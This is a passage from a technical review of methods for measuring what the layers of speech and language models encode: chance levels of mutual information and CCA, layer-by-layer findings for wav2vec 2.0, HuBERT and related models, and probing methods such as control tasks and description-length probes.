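As with normalised MI, the choice of maximum strongly affects the adjusted score when there are many more clusters than labels. *FastAMI* uses the average of the cluster and label entropies. For 5,000 clusters and 500 words, that average is about 7.2 nats, but the MI cannot exceed the label entropy, about 6.2 nats. Clusters that determined every word would then have an adjusted score of only about 0.44. With the label entropy as the maximum, they would score 1, as they do under normalised MI.

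Adjusted MI is a rescaled score, not an unbiased estimate of the true mutual information. The bias for shuffled labels differs from the bias for related ones. Paninski points out that counted mutual information is not always too high, contrary to the usual claim. The bias depends on how many cells have a positive probability. If each cluster contains only one kind of label, that number is k instead of kK, and the first-order bias is −(K − 1)/(2N), slightly below zero. Subtracting the full chance level from such a score would overcorrect, and the division in the formula compensates for this only at the very top of the scale.

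*FastAMI* also describes a standardised version, which gives the distance from the chance level in standard deviations. This is useful for testing whether any relationship exists, but less useful for comparing the strength of relationships, because the same weak relationship gives a higher value in a larger sample.

A correction can't restore differences that the design has already compressed, so it is better to start with a lower chance level. Using fewer clusters lowers it but loses some of the information in the vectors. For phones, reducing the clusters from 500 to 150 lowers the chance level from about 31% of the maximum to 12%. For words, using fewer clusters is not enough, since the chance level is still 57% with 500 clusters. Building the table of counts from the 427,000 training words instead would lower it to 5%.

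### What theory says about small samples

Paninski's results explain why a better formula can't fix an estimate made from an almost empty table. If the number of cells grows more slowly than the number of examples, the usual estimates converge to the mutual information that the clusters retain. But if the number of examples per cell stays bounded, as it does when a researcher doubles the number of cells every time the sample doubles, the error can persist however large the sample gets.

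Estimates from sparse tables also vary very little from sample to sample, so they look reliable. Paninski warns that standard confidence intervals drastically understate the error in this situation. In their 2021 speech study, Pasad and colleagues repeated each experiment on four samples, and the discrete MI typically varied by less than 0.07 nats. This is good evidence that the choice of recordings mattered little, but a chance level of 5.5 nats would also be nearly the same in all four samples.

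The common corrections do little here. The Miller–Madow correction adds (m − 1)/(2N) to each entropy, with m estimated as the number of values that occur in the sample. The jackknife recomputes the entropy with each example left out in turn and extrapolates from the differences. Paninski shows that, for equally likely values and very few examples per cell, Miller–Madow raises the entropy estimate by only half a nat and the jackknife by one nat. The joint entropy estimate for the word table is almost 6 nats too low, and applying Miller–Madow to all three entropies would lower the chance score only from 5.5 to about 5.3 nats.

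There is also a limit that applies to every method. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider procedures that give a lower bound on the mutual information and are right at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. They prove that with N examples, where N is at least 50, such a bound will almost never exceed

$$2\ln N+5\ \text{nats}$$

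Their argument is related to the birthday paradox. If a variable has a great many rare values, a sample of size N might not contain any of them twice. The sample then looks the same whether there are roughly N² such values or vastly more, although the entropy is very different. No method can guarantee the higher entropy without assumptions about the distribution. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a similar result, that the required sample size grows exponentially with the mutual information.

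For phone and word labels, this limit is not the main obstacle. With 6,900 examples the limit is about 22.7 nats, far above the 6.2 nats that 500 labels can carry. McAllester and Stratos say that assumptions such as a small number of possible values can allow accurate estimates. The limit matters more when both sides are continuous, as when comparing two layers, because the mutual information can then be very large or infinite. Guaranteeing 100 nats would take more than 10²⁰ examples.

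McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating the two entropies separately, by training models to predict the data, and then subtracting. The result is not guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound on the mutual information, but it did better than existing methods in their experiments. With balanced labels, one of the entropies is known in advance, so the held-out table above can give a lower bound on average.

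The Gaussian formula that turns canonical correlations into mutual information has its own chance level. It gives about 7.5 nats for unrelated data with 768 coordinates on one side, 128 on the other and 7,000 examples. Anyone using the formula should first compute the correlations on held-out examples.

### Reading only the order of the layers

Most speech studies use these scores to find out which layer encodes the most about a property. That is much easier to determine than how much the layer encodes, and a high chance level doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong. With CCA, the chance level is about the same for all the transformer layers of a network.

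The argument is weaker for discrete MI because the chance level also depends on how evenly the vectors fill the clusters. If the 6,900 words from one layer fell in only 1,000 of the 5,000 clusters, shuffled labels would give about 4.2 nats instead of 5.5. Two layers that encode nothing about words could therefore differ by more than a nat. The curve might fall because the distribution of the vectors changed, even if no information about the word was lost.

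There is some evidence that uneven clusters did not greatly affect the shape of the layer profiles. Pasad reports that the profiles for discrete MI were the same on the data used to fit the clusters as on the evaluation data. For words, the fitting sample was about 60 times as large as the evaluation sample, so with 5,000 clusters the chance level would have been about 1.9 nats on the fitting data and 5.5 nats on the evaluation data. Such a large change should have altered the profiles if uneven clusters were responsible for their shape.

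The order of the layers is also less certain when their scores are close. With 5,000 clusters, all the word scores may lie between about 5.5 and 6.2 nats, and a score typically varies by up to 0.07 nats between samples, so a difference of 0.05 nats between neighbouring layers should not count as a peak.

A ranking of layers does not show whether the best layer scores above chance, or whether a network encodes phones better than words. Answering either question requires a baseline for each layer. The simplest is the score for shuffled labels, plotted on the same graph.

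## What layer-by-layer studies have found

Published studies agree that the shape of a layer profile depends strongly on what the network was trained to predict. They disagree about which part of the training procedure is responsible, and only a few have tested this by changing one part at a time.

### One architecture, three text tasks

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov trained transformers with the same design, text and random starting weights, and changed only the task. One network encoded English sentences for translation into German or French. Another, a left-to-right language model, predicted each word from the words before it. The third, a masked language model, used the words on both sides to predict words that the researchers had hidden or replaced.

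At every layer of three models, one study measured discrete MI between the representation at a word's position and the word itself. The MI fell with depth in the left-to-right model and fell much less sharply in the translation model. In the masked model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers.

These curves are consistent with the models' training tasks. The top layer of a left-to-right model has to predict the next word, so it only needs details of the current word that help with that prediction. A translation system has to translate the current word, and a masked model has to output it. In the masked model, information about the current word returns in the top layers, and the surrounding positions can supply it.

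At positions where the masked model had received a random word in place of the correct one, the representation's MI with the input word fell with depth, while its MI with the correct word rose. In the left-to-right model, MI with the current word likewise fell as MI with the next word rose.

The MI estimates have an upward bias of about 1 nat, as calculated earlier, so it is important to check them with another method. For each of 100 words, the researchers collected 1,000 representations and mixed in 9,000 representations of similar words, such as "was" and "were" for "is". They then counted how often a representation's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. The resulting curves closely resembled the MI curves, which is good evidence that the shapes don't come from the counting bias. However, nearest neighbours and clusters both depend on distances between vectors, so both methods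 could miss the current word's identity if the left-to-right model still carries it at the top in directions that hardly affect distance.

PWCCA, which doesn't require clustering, gave further support. Representations at the same layer differed far more between models trained on different tasks than between models trained on the same task from different random initializations. The translation and masked models resembled each other more than either resembled the left-to-right model. In the translation model, each layer changed the representations less than the one before. The other two models didn't show this steady decline, which we would expect if their upper layers were building a prediction. The findings held for both language pairs and for training sets from 2.5 million to 38 million sentence pairs.

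Earlier researchers were puzzled that untrained networks identified the input word better than trained ones. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* explains that nothing forces an untrained network to discard details of its input. A high score for the input word therefore does not mean that a representation is better.

### The layers of wav2vec 2.0

In 2021, Pasad and colleagues found a similar fall and recovery in the speech model wav2vec 2.0. They used PWCCA to compare each transformer layer with the transformer's input, which comes from the filter layers. The similarity fell towards the middle of the network and then rose again. They call this autoencoder-style behaviour, after networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. This makes sense because wav2vec 2.0 learns to identify masked content that comes from the filter layers.

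At least one of the last two layers usually broke the trend. The irregularity disappeared when Pasad and colleagues hid parts of the audio, as in training, and examined only the hidden parts. This also raised the last two layers' MI with phones and words and lowered that of the other layers. A profile computed on intact speech may therefore understate what the top layers encode during the training task.

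They then compared the layers with outside targets. The table shows the layer where each score was highest in the 12-layer version, trained on 960 hours of speech, and in a 24-layer version trained on 60,000 hours.

| Target | Statistic | 12-layer version | 24-layer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mel filter banks | PWCCA | last filter layers, first transformer layers | fourth filter layer to transformer layer 2 |
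| Phone labels | discrete MI | layers 6–7 | layer 11 and layers 18–19 |
| Word labels | discrete MI | much as for phones | layers 12–18 |
| GloVe embeddings | PWCCA | layers 7–8 | layers 14–16 |

The safest reading of these results is that acoustic similarity is highest near the input, phones and words score well over a broad range of later layers, and similarity to GloVe is concentrated in a narrower band near the middle. Pasad and colleagues summarise the results as a hierarchy, in which acoustic information peaks first, followed by phones, word identity and word meaning, but the results support this order only loosely. In the smaller network, the curves for phones and words are similar, and the GloVe peak comes at most a layer or two later. In the larger one, the curve for phones peaks twice, the second time after the peak for word meaning.

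The dip between the two phone peaks seems to come from the amount of training data. A 24-layer version trained on only 960 hours didn't have it. Pasad and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of the network trained on more data draw more on context and retain less low-level detail.

The flat stretch for words in layers 12 to 18 could hide a dip, because with 5,000 clusters even shuffled labels would have scored about 5.5 of the possible 6.2 nats, leaving little room for a dip to show. A large hidden dip is unlikely, though, because the results for acoustic word discrimination, which involves no clustering, tracked the MI scores closely in every version of the network.

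They also tested word meaning in a way that doesn't depend on how high the GloVe scores are. They averaged each word's representations over all its recordings, then compared the similarity of word pairs with people's judgements on 11 standard collections. The best layer, layer 15 of the larger network, did better than the sound-based word embeddings and a comparison of spellings, but worse than GloVe and Speech2Vec, a model built to learn word meaning from speech. This is reasonable evidence that the network encodes some meaning beyond what spelling and pronunciation reveal.

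Where the model encodes meaning is less certain. In 2024, Pasad and colleagues compared ten speech models with the pronunciation, part-of-speech and sense vectors described earlier. For the 24-layer wav2vec 2.0, the highest correlations were in layers 8 to 11, well below the layer where the GloVe correlation peaked in the 2021 study. The two studies used different targets, samples and scoring, so it isn't clear which difference moved the peak. A statement such as "meaning is at layer 15" therefore holds only for a particular way of measuring meaning.

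In all ten models, pronunciation peaked at lower layers than grammar and meaning. In the smaller models, grammar and meaning peaked in the same layers. Pasad and colleagues contrast this with BERT, a masked language model in which different grammatical and semantic properties peak at different depths. They suggest that speech models use most of their layers to identify sounds. The overlap may also come partly from the targets, because the sense vectors encode whether a word is usually a noun or a verb.

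### A change to fine-tuning

The 2021 study led to a practical change in how to adapt wav2vec 2.0 to speech recognition. The usual method is fine-tuning, in which researchers add an output layer and continue training on transcribed recordings. Pasad and colleagues compared each layer before and after fine-tuning and found that the upper layers changed most. After fine-tuning, their similarity to the input no longer rose towards the top. In the larger network, MI with word labels increased in layers 19 to 24, while phones and word meaning showed no equally consistent gain.

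Before fine-tuning, the last layers also had relatively low scores for phones and words. Pasad and colleagues concluded that these layers might be a poor starting point for speech recognition. They tested this on the 12-layer version by replacing the weights of the top layers with random values before fine-tuning. The table gives the resulting word error rates, which are the wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken.

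| Speech with transcripts | Layers re-initialised | Clean test speech | Harder test speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3 | 49.0 → 44.1 | 56.7 → 51.8 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 20.3 → 19.8 | 29.8 → 29.3 |
| 10 hours | 1 | 11.3 → 10.9 | 20.6 → 19.4 |

With ten minutes of transcribed speech, re-initialising three layers reduced errors on clean speech by a tenth. The gains with more data are small, and because each condition has only one published result, it is hard to say whether all of them would recur if the training were repeated.

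The experiment is stronger evidence than another correlation because it tests a prediction by changing the network. But the scores only suggested that some of the top layers might be dispensable, so Pasad and colleagues chose how many to re-initialise by trying several numbers and comparing error rates on a validation set of about five hours of transcribed speech. Someone with only ten minutes of transcripts could not choose the number this way. Re-initialising the top layers also had a precedent, since other researchers had recently found that it helped with BERT.

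### How the training target shapes the profile

The top layers of wav2vec 2.0 may resemble the input because the training target comes from the filter layers. If so, networks with other targets should have different layer-by-layer profiles. In 2022, Pasad and colleagues used PWCCA with held-out scoring to test this on 11 speech models, some trained on speech alone and others also on images or video.

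Across the layers, similarity to the input fell and then rose most clearly in three models: wav2vec 2.0, a version of it trained on 53 languages, and FaST-VGS+, which also learns to match speech with images. All three learn to recover the output of the filter layers. The rise was weaker in HuBERT and WavLM, whose targets are clusters of representations from a middle transformer layer. Phone and word scores peaked in the middle layers and dropped towards the top in the first three models, but stayed high in the upper layers of HuBERT and WavLM.

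Whisper is a speech recogniser trained on transcripts, so its target is not part of the audio. In Pasad's 2025 thesis, the similarity between Whisper's layers and the input fell all the way through the network, as it did in several models trained with images or video. The fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 fits this pattern, since its upper layers became less similar to the input once transcripts replaced the original target.

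In the other case, data2vec, similarity to the input rose again in the later layers and dropped only in the very deepest. This is hard to explain by the depth of the target alone. Data2vec's target combines several of its own top layers, including the last, so if a deeper target simply made the final layers less like the input, there should be little or no recovery. One possible reason for the recovery is that data2vec predicts continuous vectors, which can retain more detail about the sound than cluster numbers can.

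FaST-VGS was another exception in 2022. It learns only by matching speech with images, yet its phone and word scores peaked in the middle layers and dropped in the top layers, much as in wav2vec 2.0. Pasad and colleagues could not explain this. The model starts from wav2vec 2.0's trained weights, so it may have kept part of that pattern.

Comparing published models can support the claim that training targets affect layer profiles, but cannot prove it. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 differ in where their targets come from, how their predictions are scored during training, and how many times they were trained from scratch. Any of these could have produced their different profiles.

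### Iterative refinement or the training objective?

HuBERT is trained in rounds called iterations, a procedure known as iterative refinement. In the first round, the researchers cluster MFCCs, the summary of the sound spectrum described earlier, and train a network to predict the cluster numbers of hidden frames. They then cluster the representations from one of this network's layers and train a new network, starting from random weights, to predict the new cluster numbers. wav2vec 2.0 is trained once and learns its target categories during training.

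The two models also use different loss functions, the formulas that measure prediction error. HuBERT has to choose the right category from all the clusters, while wav2vec 2.0's contrastive loss only requires it to distinguish the right category from a limited number of wrong ones taken from other hidden frames in the same recording.

In 2025, Huo and Dunbar separated these differences by training their own models. They gave HuBERT the contrastive loss of wav2vec 2.0 and changed nothing else, so both versions predicted the same clusters. They also trained ordinary HuBERT for a third iteration and wav2vec 2.0 for 500,000 steps, the same number as two HuBERT iterations combined. The table shows the PWCCA profiles for one-hot words.

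| Model | Loss | Source of the target categories | Word scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, iteration 1 | all clusters | 100 clusters of MFCCs | peak near 0.60 at layers 6–7, then a steep fall |
| Contrastive HuBERT, iteration 1 | contrastive | the same | much the same |
| HuBERT, iteration 2 | all clusters | 500 clusters from layer 6 of the first HuBERT | peak near 0.66 at layer 9, then a mild fall |
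| Contrastive HuBERT, iteration 2 | contrastive | the same | much the same |
| HuBERT, iteration 3 | all clusters | 500 clusters from layer 9 of the second HuBERT | higher peak and higher final layers |
| wav2vec 2.0, longer training | contrastive | learned during training | similar to iteration 1 |

Phone scores dropped sharply after layer 9 in the first-iteration models but not in the second-iteration models. A third iteration made no further difference. Speaker identity scores, by contrast, were highest in the final layers of the first-iteration models and fell there with each further iteration.

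Changing the loss function made no comparable difference to any of the three properties, while switching from the first iteration to the second changed all of them. This is strong evidence that the loss function is not the cause. More training can't explain HuBERT's results either, because wav2vec 2.0 was trained for longer.

The disagreement with the earlier studies is smaller than it appears, because "training objective" can mean either the loss function or the prediction target. In 2022, Pasad and colleagues suggested that the layer supplying the target might matter more than the form of the objective, citing earlier evidence that phone information peaks at a lower layer in a first-iteration HuBERT. Huo and Dunbar's results support that suggestion. But they count against Pasad and colleagues' 2024 statement that the form of the objective affects which layers score highest, at least if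 "form" refers to the loss.

It is unclear whether repetition itself has an effect, because each new iteration also changes the categories, which in this experiment came from MFCCs, then layer 6, then layer 9. The number of clusters also rose from 100 to 500 after the first iteration, although Hsu and colleagues found that this change alone did not improve speech recognition when the clusters came from MFCCs. The higher word scores could therefore come from deeper source layers, better source networks, or both. Training two second-iteration models, one on clusters from layer 6 and the other on clusters from layer 9 of the same first network, would help separate these explanations.

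Huo and Dunbar propose that clusters of fairly abstract representations lead the next network to form still more abstract ones. They suggest that speaker information declines because the MFCCs used for the first clusters already leave out much of what distinguishes voices, and because every training recording has a single speaker, so the network never has to compare voices within a recording. The experiment doesn't test these explanations, covers only the 12-layer size, and doesn't explain why data2vec behaves as it does.

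### Moving the target, and scrambling it

If the profile depends on the target, adding a target in the middle of a network should change the profile there. Multi-resolution HuBERT has such a target, because an auxiliary loss trains it to predict clusters from its middle layers as well as from its last one. The middle layers also have a lower time resolution, intended to help them capture larger units such as words.

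Clark and colleagues compared versions of this model with and without each feature, using CCA and discrete MI. The full model had two peaks for word identity, one in the middle and one near the end. The middle peak remained when the resolution stayed at 20 milliseconds throughout, but disappeared without the auxiliary loss. The word profile thus depends on where the network has to make predictions, not on the lower resolution.

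Speech recognition results were consistent with this. The word error rate was 5.85% for the full model, 5.82% without the lower resolution, 6.35% without the auxiliary loss and 6.34% for ordinary HuBERT. Lower resolution does make the model faster, but versions with a third resolution had clearly lower phone scores in their middle layers. Multi-resolution HuBERT's peak scores were mostly higher than HuBERT's. Clark and colleagues note that an extra training iteration may be the reason, which would fit the result of the third iteration in the 2025 experiment.

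A still more direct test is to change only the content of the target. He and colleagues did this in the 2026 experiment mentioned earlier. They scrambled the smaller cluster probabilities that S-JEPA, a speech model, had to predict, and kept the architecture, loss and initial weights the same.

They measured the effect with trained linear probes averaged over the top three of six layers, so the study has no layer profile and no CCA or MI score. Phones were easier to identify with the original targets in all three repetitions, by 1.55, 0.12 and 1.07 percentage points. In each repetition, phones tended to become easier to identify as the share of unscrambled frames rose in stages from none to all. They continued one repetition with ordinary targets, and the gap was still 1.77 points after another 100,000 training steps.

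The gains are small, and the second is close to zero. But the design isolates the content of the training target better than any comparison of published models, and the number of iterations cannot explain the difference. Together with the auxiliary-loss results, the S-JEPA result makes the training target the best-supported explanation for what speech models encode at each depth, although it concerns how much phone information is encoded, not where it peaks.

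### Hand-made features in a clinical model

Most of these studies examine general-purpose networks. Nguyen, Fredouille and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Pathological Speech Assessment Model Know about Acoustic Features?*, applied PWCCA to a medical model that rates a speaker's intelligibility from 0 to 10. Its training data came from 87 French patients treated for cancer of the mouth or throat and 40 healthy speakers. Its core is a 24-layer wav2vec 2.0 network that the researchers had fine-tuned first for speech recognition and then for these ratings.

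The targets were 25 acoustic measurements from eGeMAPS, a standard set that clinicians find easier to interpret than a network's coordinates. Each measurement was compared separately with every layer. Because each measurement has only one coordinate, it has only one canonical correlation with a layer, so the weighting in PWCCA has no effect and the score equals the correlation from an ordinary linear regression.

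The first MFCC, which mainly reflects the balance between low and high frequencies, had the highest correlation throughout the network. The next three MFCCs ranked high in the early layers but fell in later ones, while pitch and the energy of the formants (the resonances of the vocal tract) rose in the ranking. At the last layer, the average correlation was 0.77 for spectral measurements, 0.71 for pitch and loudness, and 0.65 for voice quality, which includes features such as irregular vibration of the vocal folds. The paper gives the gap between the last two groups as 12 points, but the gap is 6 points; 12 is the gap between spectral measurements and voice quality.

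There are no held-out scores or shuffled baselines, but chance is probably not the main problem. If each of the 134 recordings lasted a minute, there would be about 320,000 frames, and the chance correlation for 1,024 coordinates would be roughly 0.06, or somewhat higher because neighbouring frames are similar.

The missing comparison with the same network before its clinical training matters more. wav2vec 2.0 already correlates strongly with spectral features before it is trained on intelligibility, so these scores don't show what the clinical training added. Nguyen and colleagues point out that treatment had affected the patients' articulation more than their larynx, which would explain the lower correlation for voice quality. Alternatively, measurements of irregular vibration may be noisy in short frames, which would also lower the correlation.

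The researchers also recommend that clinical researchers prefer the highly correlated measurements and consider dropping those with low correlations, such as formant bandwidth. This goes further than the evidence supports, because a measurement can be easy to recover from a network and still carry little information about intelligibility. The researchers leave it to future studies to test whether the chosen features work as substitutes.

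### Few applications to large language models

Although the approach began partly with text, few studies from 2025 and 2026 appear to use CCA or discrete MI to compare large language models with external labels. The same seems true of speech-language models, which combine a speech network with a language model. Researchers usually use other measures to compare the layers of language models. *LinguaMap* (2026), for instance, finds the layers where languages begin to diverge by computing the cosine similarity between averaged representations of the same prompt in English and another language.

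*Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) examines how well two small language models distinguish idiomatic from conventional expressions. It measures this with Cohen's d, the distance between two group averages in standard deviations, and reports an average of 1.94 for Llama-3.2-1B and a maximum of 1.24 for Gemma-3-1B. If these distances were measured along a single projection and the groups were of equal size, they would correspond to correlations of about 0.70 and 0.53 under the formula given earlier. Canonical correlations would extend the same comparison to more than two groups.

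In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models that process both images and text to rate how concrete a word is, with and without an accompanying picture. Real pictures often made the ratings of abstract words worse. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL, the typical error on a five-point scale rose from 0.77 without a picture to 1.07 with one. Jiang and colleagues used CCA to compare the network with itself, measuring how much a picture changed the final layer's representation of a word. They trained linear probes to relate the representations to human ratings.

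Either statistic can be used with large language models, but the sample sizes from speech research would be too small. Many of these models have 4,096 or more coordinates per layer. With 4,096 coordinates and 7,000 examples, the chance level of the mean squared canonical correlation would be 0.59, compared with 0.11 for the smaller wav2vec 2.0 model. Lowering it to 0.11 would take about 37,000 examples, which are easy to collect for word labels in text but harder for properties that people have to annotate by hand.

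## Comparison with trained probes

A flexible trained probe may learn the task itself, and its accuracy may depend on choices such as its size, its optimiser (the rule for updating its weights) and when training stops. Researchers who use probes have developed answers to both concerns. Pasad's thesis tests the claimed advantages of canonical correlation and discrete mutual information by applying them and a linear probe to the same speech models.

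### How much a probe can learn by itself

If every word has its own vector, a large enough probe can learn any labelling of the words, including a meaningless one. Hewitt and Liang (2019) used this fact in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to measure how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes to give each word in a collection of news text one of 45 grammatical tags. For comparison, they created a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which counted as correct wherever the word occurred. "Agree", for example, might count as a preposition in every sentence. A probe can get the random tags right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

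A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model that computes a vector for each word in context.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
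| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

A hidden layer lets a probe learn nonlinear relations. Here, 1,000 hidden units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random ones, so the small gain on the real tags may come from memorising. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it made this one slightly less selective, and stopping training earlier didn't help. A much smaller hidden layer, less training data or a penalty on large weights could help, but only at some settings.

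The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of the layers. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which helps the probe predict both the real tags and the control tags.

The test works only if every occurrence of a word gets the same random tag. If each occurrence of "agree" had its own random tag, a probe could learn nothing that carried over to new text, and its accuracy there would fall to chance however large the probe was. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes control tasks more loosely, as random labels for inputs. Shuffling sense vectors among words, as suggested earlier, so that every recording of "family" gets the vector of "hamper", is a control task for CCA.

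A control task has to preserve the shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning to predict whether patching, or copying a state into another run, will succeed. Patches succeed more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

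Selectivity can penalise a layer for encoding words well, because it subtracts accuracy on random tags from accuracy on real ones. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a method based on prompting a language model reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was the most selective. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a representation cannot contain the information a control task needs. That assumption is doubtful, because the random tag depends on the word's identity, which most representations encode. High accuracy on random tags therefore partly reflects the representation.

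### Probes as bounds on mutual information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a probe that finds information and one that learns the task. If "encodes" means mutual information, a probe that predicts labels well on new examples has found information in the vectors, because the vectors are its only input. They recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex.

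Their argument rests on an inequality that holds on average over held-out examples:

$$I(X;Y)\ \ge\ H(Y)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(-\log q(y_i\mid x_i)\right)$$

Here q is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The formula is the held-out version of discrete MI from earlier, with the vector in place of its cluster number. The average on the right equals the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known, plus a penalty for inaccurate probabilities. The penalty cannot be negative, so a poor probe makes the estimate too low. Discrete MI estimated from counts is usually too high, because its chance level is above zero.

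Accuracy is a loose guide to mutual information. Suppose that two probes predict whether a word is "agree" or "degree", and that the words are equally frequent. One probe always gives the correct word a probability of 0.8, and the other always gives it 0.6, so both are 100% accurate. But the first probe shows that the vectors carry at least 0.68 bits about the word, while the second shows only that they carry at least 0.26 bits.

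Liu, Yeh and Glass (2024), in *Revisiting Self-Supervised Learning of Speech Representation from a Mutual Information Perspective*, computed this bound for phones from the last layer of seven speech models. With a linear probe, the bound ranged from 3.50 bits for the smaller wav2vec 2.0 to 3.87 for the larger WavLM. A three-layer probe raised the bounds by only 0.02 to 0.07 bits, so the probe's design mattered little here. Among models of the same size, those with higher bounds made fewer errors in phone recognition, but this pattern was less reliable across sizes. The smaller version of DinoSR had a slightly lower bound than the larger HuBERT (3.83 bits against 3.85) but a lower phone error rate (3.21% against 3.53%).

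The probe's design mattered more when Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, estimated the mutual information between word identity and the layers of XLS-R, a 24-layer multilingual speech model. They used 76 words from six languages. With a linear probe, the estimate was highest in the middle of the network. They then treated all the layers above a given one as part of the probe and fine-tuned them. This larger probe gave higher estimates, which fell steeply only near the top, where few layers remained to fine-tune. A probe with one hidden layer gave estimates between those of the other two. Much of the fall in the linear probe's estimates therefore reflects information that was still present but harder to extract linearly.

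Choi and colleagues explain the rise before the peak in a similar way. By the data-processing inequality, a later layer cannot contain more information about the word than an earlier one, so they conclude that the curve rises because the information becomes easier to separate with a linear probe. They cut each word out of the audio first, which rules out information from neighbouring words. But they also averaged the vectors over time, and a layer's average cannot be computed from the previous layer's average alone. The information in the averaged vector could therefore rise, a possibility they don't consider.

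A bound also can't show which of two layers contains more information, because the layer with the smaller bound might have the higher mutual information. In theory, the two layers may contain the same amount. Pimentel and colleagues show that BERT's vectors for a sentence carry exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself, because BERT computes them from the sentence alone and different sentences almost certainly get different vectors. The same reasoning would apply to an untrained network. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers need a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

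They also measured how much context adds to word identity. For part-of-speech tags, BERT gave a higher estimate than word vectors without context in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, its estimate was higher in all eleven, but by at most 12%. Part-of-speech tagging is therefore a weak test of what a network learns from context, whether the researcher uses a probe or CCA.

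### Measuring the effort a probe needs

Description-length probing is one way to measure precisely how easily labels can be extracted from representations. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine a sender who knows the representations and their labels, and a receiver who knows only the representations. The sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both share a probe that assigns probability $q$ to a label, an efficient code needs about $-\log_2 q$ bits to send that label.

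The receiver doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so the total has to include the cost of learning one. In the online version, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, using $\log_2 K$ bits for each of K classes. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on those labels, use them to encode the next block, and retrain on everything sent so far. The blocks grow until all the labels have been sent. If $t_1,\dots,t_S$ are the numbers of labels sent after each block, and $q_s$ is the probe trained on the first $t_s$ labels, the total is

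$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{s=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{i=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}}\log_2 q_s(y_i\mid x_i)$$

A probe that needs many examples predicts the early blocks badly, which lengthens the code. Voita and Titov repeated the control-task experiment on ELMo using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. ELMo's layer 0 holds word vectors without context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, random tags (kilobits) |
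|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly at this layer in eight of ten probe designs, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten. Code length also separated layers 1 and 2 consistently, whereas their order by accuracy depended on the random starting weights.

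A variational version of the method transmits the probe's weights explicitly and removes units that save fewer bits than they take to transmit. It gave similar results. At layer 0, the trimmed probe kept 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

This is a strong answer to the complaint that results depend on the probe's settings, but it doesn't settle which layer is best. Layer 1 is best by code length for the real tags, while layer 2 is best by selectivity. Layer 2 also ranks higher, by 602 kilobits to 419, when the code length for the real tags is subtracted from that for the random tags. The ranking therefore depends on whether a control is subtracted. The online method also takes longer, because it trains ten probes for each layer.

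CCA considers only linear projections, so a researcher who uses it decides in advance what counts as easy to extract. A researcher who uses a linear probe makes the same choice.

### Do the profiles agree?

Pasad compared the tools on the same six speech models and three properties used to compare the summaries of the canonical correlations. The linear classifier and discrete MI need labels, so Pasad compared them only on phones and words, not on the sense vectors.

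The linear probe's accuracy often varied across layers in the same way as the CCA and discrete MI scores. For words in the smaller wav2vec 2.0, the probe ranked the layers much as CCA and discrete MI did, with slight differences only around layers 9 and 10. Data2vec was the main exception. For phones in its smaller version, where CCA and discrete MI disagreed with each other, the probe's accuracy stayed high through the middle and later layers. For words, the probe was almost perfectly accurate in most layers, while the other scores varied.

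Pasad suggests that the tools differ because they optimise different things, and that data2vec makes word identity easy for a classifier to use, but lists the near-perfect accuracy as unexplained. A ceiling effect could partly explain it. Suppose the averages of 500 equally frequent words are all the same distance apart, and recordings of each word are normally distributed around their average with the same standard deviation in every direction. When the averages are 10 standard deviations apart, a linear classifier can identify more than 99.9% of the recordings, but every canonical correlation is only 0.30. At 20 standard deviations, the correlations rise to 0.53, while accuracy has almost no room to improve. CCA could therefore reveal differences between data2vec's layers that do not show up in accuracy.

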